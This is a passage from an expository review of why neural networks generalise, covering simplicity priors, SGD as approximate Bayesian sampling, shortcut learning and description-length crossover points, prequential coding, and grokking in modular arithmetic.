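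The network failed at $\sigma_w = 8$ even though it still strongly favoured simple functions. The simplest had about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but the average is $2^{-128}$, so each had a probability of only about 3 in 100 trillion. There are very few simple functions, and an enormous number of complex ones share the rest of the probability.

About $2^K$ functions have a complexity of $K$ bits, so each additional bit doubles their number. If the probability of a single function falls as $2^{-aK}$, the probability of drawing some function of complexity $K$ is roughly

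$$P(K) \approx 2^K \times 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}$$

When $a = 1$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If $a$ is 0.8 and two levels are 100 bits apart, a single function at the simpler level is $2^{80}$ times as probable as one at the more complex level. But the more complex level has $2^{100}$ times as many functions, so as a whole it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as probable. A preference for simple functions that is only slightly too weak therefore almost always leads to complex ones. In the measurements, $P(K)$ was nearly flat at $\sigma_w = 1$ and was weighted heavily towards complex functions at $\sigma_w = 8$.

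Training on 64 examples can't make up for this. Each example rules out about half of the irregular functions, so about $2^{64}$ are left after training, and nearly all of them do no better than chance on the remaining inputs. With the flat prior, simple functions start with a substantial share of the probability. Training then rules out the functions too simple to fit the data, and most of the remaining probability is on functions about as complex as the target.

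Raising $\sigma_w$ also changes where gradient descent starts, which could have harmed the networks in some other way. To check this, the team calculated what Bayes' rule would predict without any information about the path that training takes. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random examples with a probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The team averaged this likelihood over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, then multiplied it by the measured prior $P(K)$. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions the trained networks learned, for both kinds of network, for simple and complex targets, and for training sets of different sizes.

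In a further experiment, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. For learners that picked at random among the fitting functions, the error grew in proportion to this limit, as the classical theory predicts. For the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$, the error hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the target. These networks could represent the complex functions but almost never learned them. In 10,000 runs on one target, they found no solution with a complexity above about 70, while the chaotic networks found none below it.

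The pattern was similar on images, though the evidence is less direct because the networks were too large for the team to repeat the Bayesian calculation. Fully connected tanh networks learned from 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger values of $\sigma_w$ and greater depth made the random functions more complex and errors on new images more frequent. When the team made the target more complex by randomising a quarter or half of the digit labels, the advantage of the simpler prior shrank. No-free-lunch theorems imply that no prior is best for every possible target. A much stronger preference for simplicity than usual could put complex rules out of reach, but the team was unable to produce one in these networks.

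### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

A prior can also provide a guarantee for new cases. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random parameters label all $m$ training examples correctly. This is MacKay's evidence, with the whole network as the model. Now consider a learner that draws random parameters until it finds some that fit every example. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a theorem by David McAllester to show that its expected error $\varepsilon$ satisfies

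$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

except with probability $\delta$. The bound resembles the one from 1987, but the cost of the training labels under the prior has replaced the size of the class. The network can be as flexible as one likes, provided that it gives the actual labels a high enough probability.

They estimated $P(U)$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model equivalent to a random network with infinitely wide layers. After training on 10,000 images in two groups, a convolutional network misclassified 2.3% of new MNIST digits, and the bound was 13.4%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the error was 32.0% and the bound was 48.5%, barely below the 50% error of random guessing. The bounds imply that the network's prior could encode the 10,000 digit labels in roughly 2,000 bits but needed roughly 9,500 for the photograph labels, compared with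 10,000 bits for a plain list of either set.

Nobody trains networks by drawing parameters at random, because at 2,000 bits it would take around $2^{2000}$ draws to fit the digits once. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The bound applies to SGD only if SGD reaches each function about as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*.

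They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones, and repeated the training a million times from different random parameters. To count how often they got the same function, they compared the networks' answers on 100 new images. Only about one in $10^{25}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers has three errors or fewer. They then drew a million sets of answers from the Bayesian posterior, using a Gaussian process in place of the network.

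The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results in both. Each one's frequency usually differed by less than a factor of ten between the methods, although the average function had a probability of only $10^{-30}$. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.70% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also found good agreement, though not always as close, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several variants of SGD.

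The agreement was much weaker when 20% of the training labels were random. SGD then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for Bayesian sampling. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian results, but for only 24.3% of the SGD results. So SGD still found the probable functions, but most of its runs ended at improbable ones.

They suggest a reason for both results. If a function fills far more of parameter space than others, gradient descent probably also reaches it from far more starting points. When the differences in volume are immense, they outweigh everything else that influences the path of training. Fitting random labels requires a more complex function, and the functions that fit them differ less in volume, so the details of the optimiser matter more. This limits the explanation of why networks generalise, since many practical datasets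 contain wrong labels.

### Optimiser effects and feature learning

Gradient descent may still contribute to generalisation, despite the close agreement with Bayesian sampling. The optimiser's settings clearly affected the error, even on clean digits. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Quadrupling the step size reduced the last figure to 2.14%. The Oxford group treats such differences as part of a second question, how to improve a network that already generalises. Its first question is why the error is near 2% rather than 50%, and the prior appears to be the main reason. Experiments with Gaussian processes, which involve no network trained by gradient descent, support this view. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work by Wilson and Izmailov (2020) in which Gaussian processes, like the networks of Zhang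 and colleagues, could fit random labels yet generalised from true ones.

A more serious doubt concerns feature learning. During training, the hidden layers of a network can come to represent new properties of the input, such as an edge or the grammatical role of a word. A standard Gaussian process can't do this, because its measure of similarity between inputs is fixed before it sees any labels. The networks in the 2020 comparison had deliberately wide layers, which makes them behave much like a Gaussian process. In the thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) concludes that SGD approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, and links the breakdown of this approximation to feature learning. Mingard, Rees and colleagues expect feature learning to be an important reason why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets. They also think that much of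 the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that the optimiser adds to the network's initial preference for simple functions.

However, feature learning does not yet offer a rival explanation. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found that current theories of feature learning describe how strongly a network's internal representations change during training. That strength mostly failed to predict how well the network generalised, since a network can change its features a lot without improving them.

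Repeating the direct comparison on much larger problems would take an enormous amount of computation. The method counts how often exactly the same set of answers comes up, and doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed. The original comparison already involved training up to a million networks for 100 images. This method therefore can't show how much of a large language model's ability to generalise comes from its prior and how much from gradient descent.

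## 2020 to 2026: the simplest pattern that fits can be the wrong one

In the Oxford experiments, a preference for simple functions helped most when the target function was also simple. In a collection of photographs or texts, several patterns may predict the same labels, and the simplest may not be the one people wanted the network to learn.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word shortcut for a rule that does well on new cases from the training distribution but fails on cases from a different one. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the network could make reasonably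 good predictions without learning much about the disease.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong the preference is by giving networks two clues to the same label. Each image had a handwritten digit and a small photograph, stacked vertically. One class paired the digit 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a photograph of a truck. After training on 50,000 such images, four large image networks all reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test images did not change the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right, which shows that the photographs were learnable.

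A learner that minimised total description length would also ignore the photographs. The digits already predict every label, so a rule that also used the photographs would be longer without predicting any more labels. The right choice for such a learner is less obvious when the simpler clue is also the less accurate one.

### The crossover point between two rules

Marty and colleagues answer this with the two-part description from the 1970s. Let $L(p)$ be the number of bits needed to describe a function $p$, and let $d(p)$ be its excess bits per label, meaning the average number of bits it needs for a label beyond what the best possible predictor would need. For $N$ training examples, the ideal learner picks the function that minimises

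$$L(p) + N \cdot d(p)$$

Suppose a simple function $s$ has the shorter description and a complex function $c$ predicts better. Their totals are equal when $L(s) + N d(s) = L(c) + N d(c)$, which gives the crossover point

$$N^* = \frac{L(c) - L(s)}{d(s) - d(c)}$$

Below $N^*$ the simple function has the shorter total description, and above it the complex one does.

Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and three rules are available (the numbers here are invented). A rule based on the background takes 200 bits and is right for 89% of the photographs, so it needs 0.5 excess bits per label. A rule based on the bird's shape takes 2,000 bits and is right for 99.4%, so it needs 0.05 excess bits per label. A third rule also recognises who took each photograph and uses that photographer's habits. It takes 20,000 bits and is right for every photograph in the collection.

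| Photographs | Background rule (bits) | Shape rule (bits) | Photographer rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,050 | 20,000 |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 20,000 |
| 40,000 | 20,200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 360,000 | 180,200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,200 | 52,000 | 20,000 |

The first crossover point is 1,800 / 0.45, or 4,000 photographs, and the second is 18,000 / 0.05, or 360,000. The learner picks the intended rule only between these two points. Above 360,000, it switches to a rule that may fail on pictures by a new photographer. If the photographer rule took less than 2,200 bits, there would be no such range, and the learner would switch directly from the background rule to the photographer rule.

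The formula also helps interpret a second experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each input had 50 numbers, one of which predicted the label through a simple threshold but was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so the threshold rule was right 95% of the time. Each of the others predicted the label perfectly but needed a more complicated boundary. Networks trained on all 50 numbers relied only on the simple one and got about 95% of new cases right. Networks trained without it reached 100%. The threshold rule needs 0.1 more bits per label than the complicated rule, so an ideal learner would need ten training examples for every additional bit in the complicated rule before preferring it. Shah and colleagues did not measure that rule's length. Their dataset may have been below the crossover point, or gradient descent may have kept the simple rule when a better compressor would have switched to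 the complicated one.

### Prequential coding

Using the formula requires measuring $L(p)$. The length of the shortest program for a function is not computable, and writing out a network's parameters gives far too large a value. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculated that sending one image network's parameters as 32-bit numbers would take more than 2,500 times as many bits as listing the CIFAR-10 labels it was meant to predict. They instead used prequential coding, which is based on a 1984 proposal by the statistician A. P. Dawid.

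Imagine that Alice has a set of inputs with their labels, while Bob has only the inputs. Both start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the network's own probabilities. Both then train on that example and use the updated network to encode the next label. By the end, Bob has all the labels and can train exactly the same network as Alice, although she never sent a single parameter. If $p_{i-1}$ is the network trained on the first $i-1$ examples, the message has a length of

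$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In practice, researchers retrain the network only at certain dataset sizes and send the labels in blocks. This way, Blier and Ollivier compressed the 60,000 MNIST labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100, and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300. Random labels do not compress, because the earlier ones don't help predict the next.

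The message conveys both the labels and the network. To estimate the network's share, Marty and colleagues subtract the bits that the finished network $p_N$ would have needed for the same labels:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

The description length is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of bits per label against the number of examples. By this measure, a function is simple if the network learns it from few examples. If the network needs one bit per label for the first 300 examples and 0.1 bits per label after that, the function's description length is 300 × 0.9, or 270 bits. If it takes 3,000 examples to reach the same level, the length is 2,700 bits. The network and its training procedure play the role that the programming language plays in Solomonoff's theory.

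The subtraction needs justification because Alice's message encodes only labels, not parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proved that the remainder is, on average, at least as long as a description of the trained parameters in a code based on how often training would produce them. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels well without memorising them so thoroughly that the parameters almost reveal the labels. No one can check this condition directly for a real network. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the remainder correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. Some of that correlation is built in, because both quantities compare loss on unseen examples with loss on training examples.

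Yang and colleagues subtract the loss on the training examples. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), Donoway, Joren and colleagues instead subtract the loss on new examples from the same distribution. If a network has memorised random labels, subtracting its low training loss would count nearly all the label bits as part of the model. Subtracting its loss on new examples gives a result near zero, because this measure counts only what the network has learned that helps with new cases from the training distribution. The learning curves of Marty and colleagues also measure loss on unseen examples.

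### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues built a task with three clues they could control separately. The network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must classify the digit as low (below 5) or high (5 or above). Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the second the colours are reversed. Some versions also have a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost column. Each environment has its own bank of random patterns. The watermark is unrelated to the digit, but it identifies the environment, so a network can combine it with the colour to work out whether the digit is low or high.

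The team estimated the description length of each solution by training networks on images in which they had shuffled the clues that solution didn't use. They included partly trained networks among the candidates, since a rough idea of a digit's shape has a shorter description than a precise one. Then they trained new networks on the intact images, using datasets of many sizes. To find out which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time in the test images and measured how much the network's accuracy fell.

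One scenario had no watermarks, and three quarters of its images came from the first environment. Colour then predicted the label correctly for 75% of the images, and shape for all of them. A network that relied on colour needed 0.81 excess bits per label, and one that had fully learned the shapes needed none. Networks trained on few images used the colour shortcut, but training on more images of the same kind was enough to make them use shape instead.

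In the other scenario the two environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. The team also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, so a network that relied on shape could get at most 85% right. Colour and watermark together predicted every label, including the flipped ones, but a network had to memorise 50 patterns for each environment to use them. The networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes. With more images, they switched to the watermarks, a solution that fails in an environment with unfamiliar patterns.

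Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a range of dataset sizes that favours the intended feature, the digits' shapes. Below that range, the learner has too few examples to justify the longer description that shapes require. Above it, there are enough examples to justify memorising the watermarks. Limiting the data can therefore keep a network from relying on complicated but unreliable clues. However, the team found the lower and upper limits in separate versions of the task, and did not track the shift from colour to shape to watermarks in one growing dataset.

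They also varied the strength and complexity of the clues. The switch to shape came earlier when colour was less reliable. The switch to watermarks came earlier when shape was less reliable and later when the watermark bank was larger. Across all these configurations, the predicted and observed transition points correlated at 0.976.

The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both clues near the crossover point. Marty and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their assumption that each candidate solution uses a separate set of features. In most real tasks, many partly predictive features interact, and a network may never rely on just one. The team used only small, fully connected networks and simple images because each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch. They also had to know every clue in advance to shuffle it, which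 would be hard with ordinary photographs or text.

### Why variety helps more than volume

More photographs of the same kind increase $N$ but don't change the crossover point. Photographs from more varied places can lower it, because the background becomes a worse predictor and $d(s)$ goes up. In the bird example, if the background rule were right for 99% of the photographs, the network would need about 58,000 of them to learn the shape rule instead. At 89% it needs 4,000, and at 75% about 2,400.

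Variety may also raise the upper limit. A rule that identifies photographers gets longer with each additional photographer, just as larger watermark banks made the watermark solution longer.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derived a similar result for a linear model with bell-shaped noise. The inputs have $d$ dimensions, $k$ of which carry the intended features, and the data come from $E$ environments. A number $\gamma$ measures how much the shortcut features shift from one environment to another. The number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

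$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

Doubling the shift cuts the data requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments without increasing the shift halves the examples needed from each one, so the total stays the same. The result holds only if the environments differ in every direction a shortcut could use. If the shortcut features do not shift, the learner cannot identify the intended features, however much data it has.

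In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly identified features from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%, though the different starting points make the two gains hard to compare. They also weakened the link between bird and background in a set of images of water and land birds. With ordinary training, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 68% to 84%.

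Even with varied data, training may not find the intended features. In other simulations, an exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best practical method. So an ideal compressor might switch to the intended rule at a dataset size where a real network still relies on a shortcut.

### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Pretraining changes the description lengths in the formula. A network that already recognises birds needs few further examples to classify them, so the shape rule has a short description for that network. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on diverse data can let networks learn complex but reliable solutions from smaller datasets. Pretraining could also shorten the descriptions of some shortcuts.

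Robotics has produced some of the clearest evidence on the value of varied training data. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes robots that learned tasks such as pouring water from human demonstrations. When the training data included 32 different bottles, robots trained on an eighth of the demonstrations handled new bottles nearly as well as robots trained on all of them. Adding environments improved performance in unfamiliar places even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

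Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate datasets. In a simulated scene resembling one of those datasets, they told three such models to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a coke can, a task that occurred only in a different dataset. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety within each dataset and the minimal overlap between datasets, which let a model predict the task from the look of the scene.

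They then fine-tuned π0, a pretrained robot model, on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time, often ignoring its instructions and performing the task originally filmed from that viewpoint. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the success rate to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. These demonstrations increased the amount of data as well as its variety, but generating artificial views of the existing demonstrations also raised success to 55%.

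More variety in the training data helps only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the task. In a simulation with another model, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, so each viewpoint identified a single task. Success on new combinations fell to zero.

Language models can use sentence structure as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, already trained on three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), to complete facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. When the researchers put a fact into another area's pattern, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% in the model with one billion parameters and from 94% to 40% in the one with 13 billion. When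 they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy stayed at 90% or more. Neither a larger model nor extensive pretraining prevented the shortcut. Neither this study nor the robot studies measured description lengths, so they support the value of variety but do not test the predicted crossover points.

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves something like a watermark in their images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that ten pretrained models all represented these differences strongly. Their representations predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. Classifiers built on them mistook one cancer for another because of similarities between images from the same hospital. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found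 that no model was robust on all samples, but that models in which biological features dominated lost less accuracy to shortcuts.

More data may still help in practice. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites Kömen and colleagues' analysis of 20 pathology models, in which robustness had a correlation of 0.692 with training set size, although no model was fully robust. The benefit may come from variety rather than size, since larger collections may include more hospitals, but the correlation alone cannot separate the two.

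Testing on a different dataset reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined datasets that researchers use to test question-answering models outside their training distribution. With two exceptions, models trained on these datasets relied on the same shortcuts as a model trained on the original data, to a similar or greater degree. A model can thus use the same shortcut to do well on both the original test and the supposedly harder one.

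## 2022 to 2026: networks that memorise first and find the rule later

Whether an ideal compressor stores a list or a rule depends on the amount of data, not on training time. Real networks need time to build either solution, and some small ones memorise their training examples quickly but learn the rule only after much more training on the same data. This delayed jump in accuracy on new cases, known as grokking, lets researchers study both solutions in one network.

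### The discovery of grokking

Power and colleagues found the effect in transformers with about 400,000 parameters. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted the training examples almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps of gradient descent. On the other half of the table, it barely generalised until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only after nearly a million steps. Its loss on these held-out examples rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, which is normally a sign of overfitting, and then began to fall again.

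Anyone who followed the common practice of stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have concluded that the network could not learn division. The run also cast doubt on the idea that a network learns a rule because it can't otherwise fit the data, since this network had fitted its data hundreds of thousands of steps before it learned the rule. Its training accuracy had almost no room to improve, but its training loss could still fall because the loss also depends on the network's confidence in its correct answers.

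Such long delays were typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise in the time allowed. With more data, accuracy on held-out examples lagged less behind accuracy on the training examples.

### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that their network had learned for addition modulo 113. Researchers call such a mechanism inside a network a circuit, and this one has three steps.

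The first layer places each number $n$ on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number sits at the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. On the circle with $k = 14$, for example, adding 1 to $n$ moves it 14/113 of a full turn. The network relied on five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The middle layers then add the angles of the two inputs, $a$ and $b$. If $x$ is the angle of $a$ on one circle and $y$ the angle of $b$, two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of their sum:

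$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

Since 113 steps make exactly $k$ full turns, 150 lands on the same points as its remainder, 37.

Finally, the output layer gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is approximately a weighted sum of

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

over the five circles. For the right answer every cosine equals 1, so the five waves reinforce one another. For a wrong answer they partly cancel. The table shows the scores if all five circles have equal weight.

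| Circle | Right answer | Answer wrong by 1 | Answer wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 14$ | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| $k = 35$ | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| $k = 41$ | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| $k = 42$ | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| $k = 52$ | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first circle alone, an answer that is off by 8 looks almost the same as the right one, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113 of a turn. The other circles distinguish the two answers.

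A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose considerably. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful. Networks can also find other rules for the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes how Zhong and colleagues named this method the "clock", found networks using a variant they called the "pizza", and showed that one network can run several such algorithms in parallel.

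### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for traces of the circuit earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss shows how well the network does with only the five frequencies in its output. The excluded loss shows how well it does on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and therefore how much it still depends on memorising.

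Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised. The excluded loss fell along with the training loss, and the five frequencies contributed nothing useful. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was increasingly using the circuit for examples it had already memorised. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the rest of the memorised solution.

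The jump in test accuracy thus came at the end of a gradual process. Most of the circuit was in place beforehand, but the memorised solution was still causing wrong answers on unseen pairs. The measures can't predict such a jump in a new task, because calculating them requires the frequencies the finished circuit uses.

The sum of the squared weights fell slowly while the circuit formed and sharply during the final phase. This suggested that weight decay was driving the change. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks in this study did not grok.

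### Weight decay as a prior

In its simplest form, weight decay adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $L_{\text{fit}}$ is the negative log-likelihood, then minimising $L$ is the same as maximising a posterior whose prior is proportional to $e^{-\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2}$. This prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so large weights are improbable. The optimiser in most grokking experiments shrinks the weights slightly differently, so the equivalence is only approximate there.

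Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other changes to training. Decay towards the network's random starting values worked almost as well as decay towards zero, so they suggested that a prior in favour of near-zero weights explained only part of the benefit.

A prior in favour of small weights helps the rule only if the rule needs smaller weights than the memorised list of examples, so it differs from a prior in favour of short programs. Varma and colleagues built their explanation of grokking on this condition. They call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers from small weights. After a network has fitted every training example, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If the rule is the more efficient circuit, gradient descent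 can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one.

Efficiency alone does not produce a delay. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, a general table that was correct everywhere and a memorised table that was correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each table. The simulation reproduced grokking when the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, test loss fell immediately. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell.

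### The critical dataset size

In the experiments described earlier, Varma and colleagues found that memorising more examples takes larger weights, while applying the rule to more examples does not. Their theory therefore implies a critical dataset size at which the memorising circuit and the rule circuit are equally efficient. This corresponds to the point at which a list of the examples takes as many bits as the rule.

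From this they predicted that networks would lose the rule when retrained on too few examples, as happened in the first section. They also correctly predicted that accuracy would drop sharply, and at the same dataset size however strong the weight decay. Stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which one has the smaller penalty. Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation, since the researchers had only removed examples and not added new ones.

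They expected that some networks trained on datasets near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six had generalised only partially by the end of training, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

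### Grokking without weight decay

The main gap in this account is that networks can grok without weight decay, as happened in the run with the million-step delay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar but weaker bias towards efficient circuits.

Too much weight decay can also prevent grokking. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all ten networks learned addition modulo 97 at a decay strength of 0.1, after an average of 12,700 steps. At a strength of 1, all ten learned it after an average of 2,100 steps. None learned it at 0.01 or below, perhaps because training ended too soon. Only three learned it at 2, and none did at 5.

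Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested how weight size affects grokking. They measured the overall size of the weights when small networks grokked modular addition, then trained new networks with that size held fixed at between 85% and 115% of the measured value. The new networks still learned the rule, but each 10% increase in weight size roughly doubled the time they took. This doesn't contradict the efficiency account, because at a fixed total size a more efficient circuit still gives more confident answers.

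In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a penalty on the absolute values of the weights led to grokking while the sum of their squares increased, so measures of weight size other than the sum of squares can also favour the rule. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) proposes a different role for weight decay. After fitting the data, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, which makes its outputs larger without changing its answers, until rounding errors stop it from learning. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by preventing the scaling and the rounding errors.

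*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input has one faint feature that gives the label exactly and many that are pure noise. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the model quickly fits most of the training labels using accidental patterns in the noise. Learning to use the faint feature takes a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of that feature, so grokking occurs even without weight decay.

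Weight decay can even work against the rule in this model. The final contribution of the true feature, which would ideally be 1, is

$$\theta_* = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $q$ is the share of the labels' variation that the noise features cannot fit. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and $q$ near 0.1, a decay strength of 0.001 is enough to reduce it to zero. The rule "look at this one feature" has a very short description, but a faint feature needs large weights, so a prior against large weights penalises it heavily.

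### A race between memorising and generalising

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that grokking begins only in networks considerably larger than the minimum needed to store the training set, although it should begin at that minimum if it requires memorising first. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime $p$, with ten runs for each combination of size and prime. They estimated from separate tests on random labels that these transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters are enough to store the 6,328 training answers for $p = 113$. Networks well above the minimum size for storage still learned the rule with no delay.

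Song and Ye explain this as a race between learning the rule and memorising the data. Their generalisation time, $T_{\text{gen}}$, is the number of epochs before a network got 99% of held-out divisions right. To measure the memorisation time, $T_{\text{mem}}$, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of random labels and counted the epochs until it had fitted 99% of them. Larger networks were faster at both, but memorisation time fell more steeply with size. Small networks therefore learned the rule before they could have memorised the data, while larger ones memorised first and grokked later.

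For ten primes from 97 to 139, they fitted the formulas

$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{a}P^{-b}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{\gamma f}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $f$ is the fraction of the network's capacity that the training labels would fill. In the first formula, the fitted exponents are about −0.452 for $a$ and 1.11 for $b$, and $A$ is about 802 million. In the second, $\gamma$ is about 15.5 and $B$ about 2.94. For $p = 113$ and 150,000 parameters, nearly three times the number needed for storage, the formulas give about 170 epochs to generalise and 880 to memorise. At 500,000 parameters, they give about 45 and 16.

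Across the ten primes, the network size at which the two measured times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted, but this method still predicted the onset better than storage capacity alone.

The formulas also predict that no network of any size will grok consistently beyond a prime of 167.89, with a 95% interval of roughly 149 to 193. A larger prime means more answers to memorise, which lengthens $T_{\text{mem}}$. A larger network shortens $T_{\text{mem}}$, but it also shortens $T_{\text{gen}}$, and beyond the limit the two curves no longer meet. Song and Ye counted grokking as consistent if all ten runs showed a delay. No network size they tried met this standard at 193, 197 or 199. The five exceptions to the predicted limit, at 173, 181 and 191, were all within the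 interval.

The prediction matched the trend and approximately matched the point where consistent grokking ends, but the evidence comes from only ten primes and one family of small transformers. The gap between predicted and observed onset varied with the training settings, and tests with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive. The measured generalisation time may also include some interference from simultaneous memorising.

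### A preference for the cheaper solution or a head start
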